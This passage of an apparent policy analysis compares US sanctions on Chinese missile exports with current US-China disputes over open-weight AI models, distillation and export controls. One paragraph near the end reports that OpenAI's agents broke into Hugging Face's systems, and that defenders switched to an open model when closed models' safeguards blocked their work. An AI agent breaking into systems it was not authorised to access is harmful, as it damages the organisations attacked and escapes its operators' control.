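A threat can influence a supplier in much the same way as a payment. In the invented example, where the rival gains 3 by exporting, a payment had to exceed 3/q, where q is the chance of catching a breach. A threatened loss, L, must also exceed 3/q. But a payer must keep paying for as long as the rival behaves well, while a threat that works costs almost nothing.

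If a threat fails, the government must either carry it out, usually at some cost to its own companies, or back down. The rival will therefore consider how likely the penalty is. If r is the chance that the government imposes the penalty after catching a sale, L must exceed 3/(q × r). With q and r both at one half, the threatened loss must exceed 12, four times what the rival gains from the sale.

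### The Silkworm sales to Iran

Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, argues in detail that American pressure changed China's behaviour. His clearest example predates the American missile sanctions law. From late 1986, China supplied Iran with Silkworm anti-ship missiles, which threatened oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and the American warships escorting them. American diplomats complained, with little result. In October 1987 a Silkworm hit a tanker sailing under the American flag, and the Reagan administration suspended its plans to let China buy more advanced technology, such as supercomputers.

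China denied selling the missiles, even after an American official showed its foreign minister satellite photographs of the ship loading in China and unloading in Iran. But in March 1988 the minister said publicly that China had taken strict measures to keep Silkworms from reaching Iran, and the United States lifted the suspension.

Medeiros thinks the pressure worked because the United States asked for little and China was selling mainly for money. China also had a lot to lose, since it wanted American technology and still cooperated with the American military against the Soviet Union. But pressure was not the only influence, since in 1988 the United States began to arrange for China to launch American satellites.

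### Miller's study of nuclear sanctions

The broader evidence for pressure comes from countries that wanted nuclear weapons. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) analyses countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, lists the occasions when the United States imposed sanctions over nuclear programmes, and examines South Korea and Taiwan in detail.

In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. Nicholas Miller of Brown University found that after this, countries heavily dependent on the United States were less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes. He counts both economic and security dependence, including trade, aid and the presence of American troops. According to Miller, nearly a dozen countries started such programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since.

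The sanctions that the United States actually imposed look much less effective. In his later book, *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), Miller found that they succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases once a programme was under way. He attributes this to a selection effect. The governments with most to lose from sanctions never start a programme, so the United States ends up punishing governments that expected sanctions and went ahead anyway. In a collection of reviews of the book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann compares judging sanctions by these cases to judging speed limits by counting tickets, which leaves out everyone who slowed down.

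Imposing sanctions can still work on a government that misjudged the risk of being sanctioned. South Korea and Taiwan started their programmes before Congress passed its laws, and both gave them up under American pressure. Miller (2014), a doctoral thesis on the same subject, adds Pakistan as a case where a credible threat stopped work for a time.

The reviewers raise two doubts about the cause. Julia Macdonald points out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began work around the same time as the American laws, and that Miller has little direct evidence of how the threatened governments saw the danger. Miller replies that controls by suppliers should have affected every buyer, yet the countries that stopped starting programmes were those aligned with the United States. This is a good answer to the first doubt, but he concedes the second and says that many of the relevant documents are still secret.

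### From buyers to suppliers

Miller's main finding is about countries that wanted a weapon for themselves, while China was selling missiles to others. Another reviewer, the historian Jayita Sarkar, argues that American policy looks much less effective once suppliers are included, because Washington struggled to control its allies' nuclear exports in the 1970s and 1980s. Miller answers that European allies exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil and Egypt before 1980, but that there are no clear cases of European governments sponsoring such transfers afterwards.

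Miller's answer suggests that pressure can work on suppliers, but those suppliers relied on the United States for their defence. China relied on it for markets and technology instead, so the United States could threaten to restrict trade but not to withdraw protection.

A government will usually give up an export sale more readily than a weapon it thinks it needs to survive, so in that respect a supplier should be easier to deter than a country seeking the bomb. But the United States is less likely to catch a sale than a bomb programme, because a programme takes years and large facilities, while a supplier can ship parts in a few weeks. It must therefore threaten a larger loss to prevent the sale.

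By the time Congress passed the missile sanctions law in November 1990, China had already developed the M-9 and M-11 for export and found buyers. Like South Korea and Taiwan, it had started before the threat of sanctions was credible. If Miller is right, the first sanctions, which China may not have expected, should have had the most effect. The dates fit, since China made its first promise five months after the sanctions of June 1991 and its second more than 13 months after the sanctions of August 1993. But two cases are too few to confirm this, and the F-16 sale to Taiwan had damaged relations between the two rounds of sanctions.

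A selection effect may also explain which Chinese companies kept selling. By 2008 the state arms company NORINCO, which had foreign business to protect, had promised to observe export controls. Small traders such as Li Fangwei had much less to lose and kept appearing in American sanctions notices. The threat of sanctions could therefore have deterred larger companies even though many sanctions failed to stop these traders.

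Sales that never took place do not appear in the sanctions record. Medeiros reports that China cancelled its M-9 deal with Syria in the early 1990s, although Huang's study lists the missiles among China's transfers. If Medeiros is right, outside pressure succeeded, but not only American pressure. He thinks Israel, which had a large arms trade with China at the time, probably helped bring about the cancellation.

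### Why the missile sanctions had limited effect

Most of the companies named in American missile sanctions had no American business to lose. Penalties on a whole sector had more effect, but they also hurt American companies. When the United States stopped satellite exports to China, China Great Wall lost launches and American manufacturers lost sales.

The Clinton administration soon softened the 1993 sanctions by moving the licences for three satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Wolfsthal noticed no effect on China's attitudes or behaviour. The concession reduced China's loss and obtained nothing in return, and it showed that American companies could get the sanctions relaxed.

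Waivers weakened the threat further. By the end of 2000, the United States had waived missile sanctions on China three times in exchange for promises. A Chinese company considering a sale to Pakistan could reasonably expect any penalty to be temporary. In the invented example, each waiver lowered r, so the United States had to threaten a larger loss to get the same restraint.

However, a government cannot refuse all waivers, because a supplier will change its behaviour only if it expects to benefit. *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary by Miller for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States has damaged its own threats by punishing countries that gave up weapons programmes. Its examples are Libya, which gave up its programmes in 2003 and whose government NATO helped to overthrow in 2011, and Iran, on which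 Washington reimposed sanctions in 2018 although Iran was keeping to its nuclear agreement.

China had a similar but milder experience between 2002 and 2004. After it issued export regulations, the United States imposed new sanctions and opposed its entry to the MTCR. Chinese companies were still selling, but an official who had argued for the regulations could not point to much that China had gained from them.

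### Taiwan and the counter-linkage

China also used linkage against the United States. After the sale of F-16s to Taiwan in September 1992, Chinese officials treated restraint on missile exports as something they could withhold until Washington limited its arms sales to the island, as they said it had promised in 1982.

Hardly any government except the United States pressed China persistently about missiles, and no other government imposed sanctions. Medeiros thinks American pressure therefore encouraged Chinese officials to see their promises as political commitments to Washington, which depended on how Washington treated China, rather than as part of an international rule that China would follow for its own sake.

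They also argued that the MTCR was unfair. It does not cover manned aircraft, although a fighter-bomber can carry a nuclear weapon farther than an M-11 can, and often more accurately. In 1991 China's president, Yang Shangkun, answered American criticism of Chinese arms sales with a Chinese saying: "Only magistrates are allowed to set fires."

China had a military reason to care more about aircraft than missiles. As Wolfsthal explained in 1994, several countries had been able to hit China with missiles for years, so a few more countries with missiles made little difference. But China's air force flew mostly ageing copies of Soviet aircraft, and the F-16s would greatly improve Taiwan's. Wolfsthal thought the Chinese complaint about a double standard was justified. He proposed that the United States restrict sales of advanced aircraft to the region and that China agree unambiguously to stop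 selling the M-11. He expected this to be harder for the United States than for China.

The two governments never made that bargain, and American arms sales to Taiwan did not prevent China from tightening its rules. The F-16 sale went ahead, but China signed the joint statement on missiles in October 1994. In April 2001 President George W. Bush offered Taiwan another large package of arms, including destroyers and submarines, and China still published its export regulations 16 months later.

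American arms sales to Taiwan may have affected whether China kept its promises. Medeiros believes that China sometimes exported missile goods to Iran and Pakistan in retaliation for American actions. But Kan thinks China had probably planned the M-11 delivery of November 1992 before the American decision to sell F-16s to Taiwan. If so, China was using Taiwan to justify a sale it intended to make anyway. In either case, American officials considering sanctions had to deal with a dispute about Taiwan as well as one about missiles.

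### Why China tightened its controls

Between 1994 and 2004, China moved from a promise about complete missiles to a published control list and an application to join the MTCR. American pressure is one possible reason. Others are payment, concern for China's reputation, the growth of arms-control expertise in Beijing, and President Jiang Zemin's July 1998 order that the army give up its businesses. Each would lead us to expect the changes at different times.

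| Explanation | When China should have tightened its controls | What the dates show |
|---|---|---|
| American pressure | While sanctions were in force or imminent | China made all three promises and issued the 2002 regulations at such times |
| Payment | After a good offer, even without sanctions | China refused the offer of March 1998, and the 2002 regulations earned no waiver |
| Reputation | When many countries were watching | This fits the 2004 application better than the earlier promises to Washington |
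| Expertise | Gradually, with better rules each time | The rules did improve, but mostly in steps that followed disputes over sales |
| Army divestment | After July 1998 | Complete missile sales had largely stopped before then, and sales of parts continued afterwards |

Pressure and payment are hard to separate because waiving sanctions both ends a penalty and gives a reward. In March 1998, when the United States had no missile sanctions in force against China, it offered more satellite launches, and China refused. In August 2002 China acted while sanctions were in force, and received no waiver. Both episodes suggest that pressure works better than payment, but neither is decisive. The United States demanded a great deal in return for its 1998 offer, and by August 2002 China was preparing for a summit that it wanted to go well.

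A political reward of this kind also helped produce the first promise. After the Tiananmen killings, Deng Xiaoping wanted to repair relations with the West and restart economic reform, but he faced opposition from conservatives who expected a confrontation. Medeiros argues that an agreement with Secretary of State James Baker during his November 1991 visit helped Deng's side by showing that China could still do business with Washington. The visit therefore gave China's leaders a political reason to get the sanctions lifted.

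The pressure explanation fits the dates of China's promises better than it fits China's exports. China delivered M-11s to Pakistan after the first waiver, and a Chinese company shipped missile parts there within months of the third, so pressure may have worked only while it lasted. Medeiros also found that American officials tended to exaggerate what China had promised. He notes that Baker said in Beijing that the 1991 pledge covered the M-11, but later acknowledged publicly that it did not. The first apparent breach may therefore have resulted at least partly from American overstatement of the pledge.

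In Medeiros's account, the effect of pressure varied with whether China accepted the rule in principle, whether the government could control its exporters, and whether restraint conflicted with other foreign policy aims. On nuclear exports, China came to accept the rule, and its nuclear industry was small and centralised. On missiles, few Chinese officials thought an international rule existed, the aerospace industry was large and eager to export, and China wanted to help Pakistan. He still credits the United States with the modest changes on missiles, because hardly anyone else was pressing for them.

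Medeiros finished his dissertation in June 2002, two months before China issued the missile regulations. His later book argues that American diplomacy also shaped China's gradual recognition of the dangers of proliferation, according to *Reluctant Restraint*, the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of it. If so, China may have accepted controls under pressure at first and later partly because it agreed with them.

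Other scholars, including Wendy Frieman, Michael Swaine and Iain Johnston, give more weight to China's general integration into international institutions. Medeiros accepts this explanation for China's decision to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which almost every country had joined. He thinks that decision had little to do with specific American policies. He rejects the explanation for missiles, where there was no comparable treaty and China made its promises in talks with the United States. His argument is convincing for the 1990s. China's 2004 application to join the Missile Technology Control Regime is different, because it went to all the regime's members and came in the same year that China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Reputation probably mattered more by then, though American sanctions were also frequent that year.

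Expertise explains China's ability to write such rules better than it explains the decision to write them. Medeiros found almost nothing about missile proliferation in China's main foreign affairs journals of the late 1980s. Chinese aerospace organisations began to study the MTCR in the 1990s, after the United States had imposed sanctions and China had accepted the basic guidelines. By 2002 Chinese officials could write a control list that closely followed the MTCR's Annex. This expertise was partly a result of American policy, since official talks and academic exchanges with Americans had helped to train the specialists.

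The army's withdrawal from business is the explanation with the least support. The two companies that the United States sanctioned in 1991 served the aerospace industry, so ordering the army out of business would not have removed their reason to export. The withdrawal may have made later enforcement easier by reducing the number of powerful owners who could resist the foreign and trade ministries. Some arms exporters did have close ties to the military, including Poly Technologies, which negotiated the DF-3 sale to Saudi Arabia.

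### The distillation dispute of 2026

The United States has begun to threaten Chinese AI companies much as it threatened missile exporters. In July 2026 American officials accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of distilling leading American models to build its new model, Kimi K3. They said they would investigate Chinese companies for distillation and might impose sanctions for stealing American intellectual property.

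China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). It denied that Chinese companies had copied American models, saying the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and were a double standard. It also defended distillation in general, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models and that some large American multinationals regarded it as a common technique. The ministry promised to take "all measures necessary" against any action that substantially harmed China's interests.

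The ministry pointed out that nearly 200 American startups had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. China had an obvious reason to publicise this, but Washington does face a problem here, similar to the one with satellites. If sanctions take away a product that American companies use, those companies will lobby against them, and China will have reason to doubt that the sanctions will be imposed or will last.

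The American threat was also meant to stop Chinese companies from copying American models, not from supplying dangerous models to third parties. A government that uses the same sanctions for both purposes weakens each threat. If Washington has already sanctioned a Chinese developer for distilling American models, the developer has less to lose by releasing a model that Washington wants it to withhold. The developer would also doubt that withholding the model would bring relief from American restrictions, because the United States limits China's access to chips mainly to keep its own lead.

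### China's power to retaliate

In the early 1990s China could answer American sanctions by refusing to talk or by making another missile sale, but it had few ways to hurt American companies. It now has export controls of its own, and has used the threat of them to get an American export control relaxed. In October 2025 it announced broad new restrictions on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. Within weeks, Trump and Xi agreed a truce under which China suspended the new restrictions for a year and the United States suspended a rule extending its export blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms.

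*China increases pressure by ramping up sanctions and anti-sanctions toolkit* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS, describes how China has since added to these powers. On 22 June 2026 the commerce ministry put ten American organisations on its Export Control List. Chinese exporters may no longer sell them dual-use items, and nobody in any other country may transfer such items of Chinese origin to them. China thus claims authority over sales between foreigners, as the United States does with chips that contain American technology.

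On the same day, the ministry issued rules for investigating foreign governments and companies that it believes threaten China's supply chains. It can investigate a foreign company for disrupting normal transactions with Chinese firms, then restrict the company's trade and investment in China and bar its staff from entering or working there. China could therefore penalize a foreign company that stopped dealing with a Chinese AI developer because of American sanctions.

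These powers make it more damaging for the United States to carry out a threat of sanctions, though sanctions remain possible because China would also suffer if it drove away foreign customers and investors. Chinese officials can reasonably expect Washington to hesitate before sanctioning a major AI company, which it did not have to do before sanctioning China Great Wall in 1991.

### How much leverage remains

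Economic power has shifted just as much. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) reports that China's share of world output, adjusted for price differences, rose from 3.2% in 1990 to 19% in 2021, while the American share fell from 20% to 16%. By this measure, the American economy was about six times the size of China's when the United States passed its missile sanctions law, and is now somewhat smaller than China's.

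Anderson and colleagues argue that a weaker United States will have to "pay more" for restraint, partly because its targets can turn to other powers. In 2014 Washington asked Vietnam to give up uranium enrichment in return for nuclear cooperation, but had to settle for a non-binding statement because Russia and Japan were willing to sell reactors with fewer conditions. Iran sold more oil to China in 2022, under American sanctions, than it had in 2017 without them. Pressing the third party instead of the supplier has therefore become harder too.

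Total output is only a rough guide to leverage, however, because even a small part of a rival's trade can matter a great deal if the rival cannot replace what it buys. Chinese AI developers still cannot get enough advanced chips at home. In this respect the United States may have more leverage over Chinese AI than it had over Chinese missiles, since China could build an M-11 without American satellites.

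But the United States has already used much of that leverage. In 1991 China was still buying American computers and launching American satellites, so Washington could threaten to end both. By November 2026 it had restricted both the sale of its most advanced chips to China and Chinese companies' access to them abroad. It can no longer threaten to impose those restrictions, only offer to relax them, which would be a payment. It could still threaten to end the H200 sales it began allowing in January 2026, but that would work only if Chinese companies came to depend on those chips, which Beijing has tried to prevent.

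## The view that a rival gains more by supplying others

When some suppliers refuse to sell, another can take the customers they turn away. It may also win allies and influence, because buyers value the only seller willing to supply them. A rival that held back would lose these opportunities as well as the revenue from a few missiles. It would therefore want more in return for stopping, and would accept heavier penalties before it gave in.

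Chinese officials and scholars say that missile export rules are unfair and that a country has no duty to obey rules it had no part in writing. They seldom argue that exports are profitable. Letting China help write the rules might satisfy their complaint, but it would not replace what China gains from exporting.

### Chinese objections to the MTCR

In March 1991 China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, told a press conference that China had not attended a meeting of MTCR members in Tokyo and therefore "should not be called upon to assume corresponding obligations".

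Yanping Chen, a researcher at George Washington University, set out this argument more fully in *The Need for a Greater Chinese Role in Missile Non-Proliferation Issues* (1994). She pointed out that the seven founding governments never consulted China. China regarded the M-9 and M-11 as tactical, or battlefield, weapons, but they were strategic under the founders' definitions. Chen thought negotiators could have settled this difference in the 1980s if China had taken part. She also objected that the United States acted as "judge, jury, and policeman" over an agreement that was not a treaty.

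Chen proposed rebuilding the MTCR with China among its central decision-makers, much as governments were then turning a Western-led trade agreement into the World Trade Organization. Chinese officials had asked for such a role when Secretary of State Warren Christopher visited Beijing in March 1994.

Wolfsthal replied that several countries that had not helped to found the regime were now following its rules. He thought the real cause of the dispute was that China considered missile sales less dangerous than the United States did. He doubted that China's presence at the original talks would have changed the limits on missiles or added limits on aircraft. If China would have weakened the missile limits, he wrote, its exclusion was fortunate. The M-11 dispute supports his main point, because lengthy discussions of that missile between China and the United States did not prevent the sales of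 1992 and 1993.

Wolfsthal did share the Chinese complaint that the MTCR leaves out piloted strike aircraft. Sha Zukang, for years a leading Chinese arms control diplomat, extended the complaint to missile defence. According to the Arms Control Association, he said in January 1999 that American cooperation with Japan or Taiwan on missile defence would be a form of missile proliferation, because much of the technology could also be used in offensive missiles.

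By September 2021 Sha had retired and no longer wanted China to join. According to the South China Morning Post's *China should ‘fine-tune’ nuclear weapons policy amid US pressure, ex-diplomat says*, he told a conference in Beijing that China should write its own rules on missile exports. He accused the United States of using exemptions within the MTCR to apply double standards, citing South Korea as an example. Alberque and Wright confirm that Washington lifted its last limits on South Korean missile development that year. But those limits concerned missiles South Korea built for itself. The MTCR leaves both its members and China free to build such missiles.

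Chinese officials also object that the regime expects China to follow rules it has no vote on. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that all countries, especially developing ones, should have the right to take part in making export control rules. A Chinese white paper of December 2021 called for "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" controls, as Wang and Lau reported in the South China Morning Post.

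Opinion in China was more favourable for a time. *HCoC and China* (2024), a European study of Chinese missile policy, found that between about 2006 and 2013 many Chinese academics argued for stronger export controls at home, partly to win international respect. In 2011 the foreign ministry's page *The Missile Technology Control Regime* credited the regime (MTCR) with a "certain positive role" in preventing the spread of missiles. But China's failed application to join in 2004 also bred cynicism. Ren Yuanzhe of China's Foreign Affairs University wrote in 2012 that the MTCR mainly served Western developed countries, especially the United States.

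China's absence from the Hague Code of Conduct casts some doubt on its stated preference for universal rules. The code, adopted in 2002, is open to every state and does not prohibit missile exports. It asks governments to exercise restraint in their own missile programmes, describe their missile policies each year and announce launches in advance. According to *HCoC and China*, China fears revealing too much about its own missiles and worries that the code could gradually turn into another MTCR. A vote on the rules might therefore not have been enough to make China accept them.

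### What China gained from selling missiles

The DF-3 deal shows how much an outside supplier can gain when others refuse. Saudi Arabia first asked the United States for short-range missiles and F-15 fighters, and turned to China after Congress objected. The deal reportedly earned the Chinese army's trading company close to $3 billion for missiles that the army was already replacing. China's foreign ministry supported the sale as a way to draw Saudi Arabia away from Taiwan, and in July 1990 Saudi Arabia established diplomatic relations with Beijing.

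Exports also helped keep Chinese missile factories in business when the army was not buying enough. Wolfsthal noted that few other countries still sold ballistic missiles, so China could charge high prices. China faced less competition the more widely other suppliers observed the MTCR.

China later found customers for missiles that stay just within the limits. *HCoC and China* lists the systems it has offered for export, including these four:

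| Missile | Range | Payload | Reported buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B611 | 150 km | 480 kg | Turkey |
| BP-12A | 280 km | 480 kg | Qatar |
| M-20 | 280 km | 480 kg | None known |
| SY-400 | 400 km | 200 kg | Myanmar |

None of these is a Category I missile by its published figures. The American argument about the M-11, that a lighter load would take it past the threshold, does not apply to the BP-12A, whose published payload is 480 kg. A lighter load would increase its range but leave the payload below 500 kg, while a load of 500 kg would shorten its range. The sale to Qatar therefore broke no promise. When a threshold is precise, a supplier knows what it can sell without giving others grounds to complain, as well as what it must not sell.

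### Gheorghe's theory of the nuclear market

Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that competition among suppliers helps explain how far and how fast nuclear weapons spread. When suppliers form a cartel, fewer countries can obtain what they need for a weapons programme. Suppliers can hold a cartel together more easily when few great powers dominate. As the number of powers grows and their rivalry intensifies, cooperation gets harder and nuclear weapons may spread faster.

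A sole supplier can insist on inspections or withhold the most sensitive technology, but a buyer with several potential suppliers can press each to relax its conditions by threatening to go elsewhere. The temptation to sell can be strong. In 1975, West Germany sold enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil while suppliers were still negotiating common rules.

The invented example shows why restraint is harder to sustain with more competitors. A supplier that suffers a harm of 7 and gains 5 by exporting does better to hold back only if it is at least 71% sure that its one competitor will do the same. If there are n competitors and each independently holds back with probability p, they all hold back with probability pⁿ, so the supplier does better to hold back only if pⁿ is above 5/7. That requires p to be above about 85% with two competitors, 93% with five and 97% with twelve. Suppliers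 may therefore fail to hold back even if they all fear the buyer, because one defector is enough to do the harm.

This calculation exaggerates the problem in one respect, because it assumes that each supplier still gains 5 when others are selling too. Competition usually lowers prices, which makes it less tempting to sell when others already do. But a supplier can still earn just as much by being the only one to sell.

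For AI, the prediction depends on whether one counts companies or governments. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, found more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful models openly. If each decided for itself, a cartel would have little chance. But Beijing can regulate them all, so an agreement to restrict the strongest models might at first need only a few governments. The rivalry between the United States and China is therefore a bigger obstacle today than the number of governments. As more countries learn to build such models, both the rivalry and the number of governments will make agreement harder.

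China also has an unusually large share of the market for open-weight models. In a December 2025 ranking of these models by users' votes, which Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce, Chinese developers made 23 of the top 25. The other two came from OpenAI in the United States and Mistral in France. At that time, Beijing alone could have removed most of the strongest open models from future supply, but it would also have given up China's lead.

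### Armed drones

Armed drones are the clearest recent case of suppliers competing for sales that the MTCR discourages. Large drones can carry heavy loads over long distances, so the regime applies the same strong presumption against export to them as to missiles. For years the United States sold armed drones to only a few close allies. China sold them to countries that the United States had refused, including Jordan and the United Arab Emirates.

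According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which tracks arms transfers, China delivered 282 combat drones to 17 countries over about a decade up to the early 2020s, while the United States delivered 12, all to Britain and France. The Chinese drones were cheaper and came with fewer conditions. Many were also close to the threshold, including the Wing Loong II, which according to its maker has a payload of 480 kg, the same as the BP-12A.

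American restraint therefore kept buyers from getting American drones, but they could still get armed drones from other suppliers. As in the invented example, a supplier whose rival is exporting anyway does better to export too. The United States reached a similar conclusion when it loosened its reading of the rules for slower drones in July 2020, and again in September 2025, when it decided to review sales of large drones like sales of fighter aircraft. Reuters reported at the time that the second change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s, which are large American armed drones.

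The first change did not quickly win back the market. In November 2020 the Trump administration proposed selling the United Arab Emirates 18 armed drones for almost $3 billion, but the deal stalled. Turkey, an MTCR member, was also a competitor and has sold its TB2 drone to more than 30 countries. The TB2 carries only about 150 kg, so the regime's strong presumption of denial does not apply to it. American manufacturers would have faced competition even if China had joined the regime and obeyed it.

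Alberque and Wright expected the American reinterpretation to begin a broader retreat from the presumption of denial, and more states outside the regime to sell what its members would not. The second American change bears out the first prediction. It also lends some support to China's complaint about aircraft, although the United States removed the difference in treatment between aircraft and large drones by loosening the rule for drones, which was not what China wanted.

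### Why Chinese companies publish their models

Chinese AI companies have strong reasons to give their models away. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat every rival in a blind test of web design and coding by developers. Moonshot put the full weights online on 27 July, the day China's commerce ministry rejected American charges of distillation. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model.

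One reason is China's shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that four American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion by one estimate. Another estimate put Chinese investment at up to $98 billion, still less than a third of the American figure.

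A company that offers API access needs chips to answer every customer's questions. If it publishes its model's weights, customers can run the model on their own chips. Outside developers also improve the model at their own expense, and Chinese companies can build on one another's work without repeating the most expensive stage of training.

Publication helps Chinese chipmakers too. They can study a popular model's weights and adapt their chips and software to run it well, which makes developers less dependent on Nvidia. Liang estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's, so better software is especially valuable to Chinese chipmakers.

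Open weights also help an unfamiliar company enter foreign markets. Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) kept its main model closed in 2024 but changed course after DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, explained that Americans would not trust a Chinese company's API. By publishing the weights, Zhipu could become well known first and earn money from related services later. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, also began publishing its main models in June 2025.

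These commercial reasons suggest that the government did not have to order companies to publish their models. Meinhardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek appears to have succeeded with little or no direct state support. National policy has nonetheless encouraged open-source AI since 2017, and some local governments now fund it. Luong counts 337 open Chinese models by 2025, up from 32 in 2022, but does not settle whether China chose this strategy freely or out of necessity. If necessity was the main reason, China might publish less once it had enough chips.

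Chinese experts also defend open weights on security grounds. At a meeting convened by a court in May 2026, Gu Lingyun of Peking University called them digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty. A government or army that has the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no foreign company can cut it off. This is a reason for Chinese agencies to hold the weights, but it doesn't justify publishing them, because a Chinese developer could install a closed model on a ministry's own computers.

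The strategy has won many users. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American developers with 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of new models adapted from existing ones were based on Chinese models. By early 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had been adapted more than 100,000 times. These figures measure interest better than use, because nobody can count how often people run a model on their own machines. But some adoption is clearly serious. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, built a model on Qwen.

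The competition may also be changing American policy, as it did with drones. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI action plan encouraged American companies to publish open models, partly because such models could become global standards. OpenAI published the weights of two language models the next month, its first such release since 2019.

### The offer to developing countries

China presents its open models as help for countries that cannot build their own. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based there and aims to narrow what China calls the "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries. The organisation has 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy.

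Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up in the previous decade to finance projects in developing countries. The bank must approve and pay out each loan, but anyone can already download China's models. China also has founding members who may want to keep that access, and it would risk disappointing them by agreeing with Washington to restrict its models.

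China supplies AI models to other countries partly to gain influence. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argued in June 2026 that countries which adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting rules alone. China could not shape the MTCR's rules, but it may be able to set AI standards simply by supplying the models that other countries use.

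The moral argument is that denial worsens inequality between states. If a few rich countries keep the best models to themselves, their companies and scientists will advance faster, and everyone else will depend on their permission. China's 2025 plan for global AI governance refers to equal rights to develop and use AI. Pakistan, a founding member of the new organisation, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Pakistan made a similar complaint about the MTCR in 1997.

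Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the same meeting that openness could also improve safety. When OpenAI's agents broke into his company's systems in July, its staff tried to defend them with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the staff used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue's company depends on open models, but its experience shows that withholding a capability from attackers can also deny it to defenders.

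The fear of losing access is reasonable. In June 2026 an American licensing requirement led Anthropic to disable two of its models for everyone, including customers in countries that Washington did not want to punish. A country with its own copy of a model could have kept using it.

But open weights do not make countries equal. Poor countries still need chips and electricity to run a large model, and many will rent both from foreign companies. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Huawei sells DeepSeek's models through its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in Africa. These customers may depend on Huawei much as others depend on American companies. The argument about inequality also applies best to general-purpose models. A farmer or hospital loses little if developers remove a model's ability to design a pathogen, provided they can do so without damaging its other abilities.

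### Whether openness will keep paying

Some Chinese companies don't publish their best models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models but sells access to Qwen 3 Max only through an API. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish everything, while its managers cared more about API revenue. Companies that can attract paying customers and have enough chips to serve them gain less from giving a model away.

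Even for smaller companies, the profits remain uncertain. Meinhardt and colleagues found that these companies mostly hope to lead users of their free models to other products. A company that is already well known may prefer to charge for its next model, particularly if it leads the market. The popularity of open Chinese models also depends on foreign governments allowing them, and by July 2026 officials and politicians in Washington were discussing bans based on a model's country of origin.

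The danger may also grow. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights changed little, because most people lacked the computing power to threaten China with them and the United States already had better models. The point about computing power will weaken as chips become cheaper and developers find ways to run capable models on fewer of them. The engineer's argument also covers only threats to China, and other countries might be harmed.

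Meinhardt and colleagues think a serious accident or security threat could lead Beijing to restrict open models quickly. In 2020 the government began a sudden crackdown on China's internet companies, despite their commercial success. Chinese scholars and officials are already discussing limits on the strongest models.

Publishing models openly could also become more valuable to China as they grow more capable, since the countries it wants to influence will want its best models. But most of the benefits described here come from ordinary models that translate, write code or run a customer service line. China would almost certainly refuse a demand to stop publishing altogether, which would threaten all of these benefits. It would give up much less by withholding a few models with specific dangerous abilities, especially if American developers withheld theirs too.

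## The view that a rival will control its exports without joining anything

A government can restrict a technology for its own reasons, without promising anything. It may want to guard its companies' best work, protect military secrets or keep criminals from using the technology against it. If two rivals each do this, their separate rules may keep the same technology from the same third parties, without either having to join a regime, trust the other or reward the other's restraint.

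On this view, China's own laws matter more than whether it would join an AI version of the MTCR. The United States and China each acted alone in 2026. In June the United States required a licence for foreign use of two American models, and in October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.

### Why a supplier might hold back alone

In the invented example, a supplier that gains 5 by exporting and suffers a harm of 2 exports no matter what the other supplier does. Suppose that exporting also lets the rival copy the technology, which does the supplier a further harm of 6. If it exports, it ends with 5 − 2 − 6 = −3. If it holds back, it ends with 0 when the other supplier also holds back, and with −2 when the other exports. Holding back is better in both cases, so the supplier doesn't need to know what its rival is doing. Holding back is better whenever the harm from copying is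 greater than the gain from the sale.

However, the supplier loses the 6 because its rival gets the technology, not because of anything the third party does. If the supplier can serve the third party without letting the rival copy anything, it avoids that loss. Exporting then leaves the supplier better off by 3 again, so it sells, and the third party can do as much harm as before.

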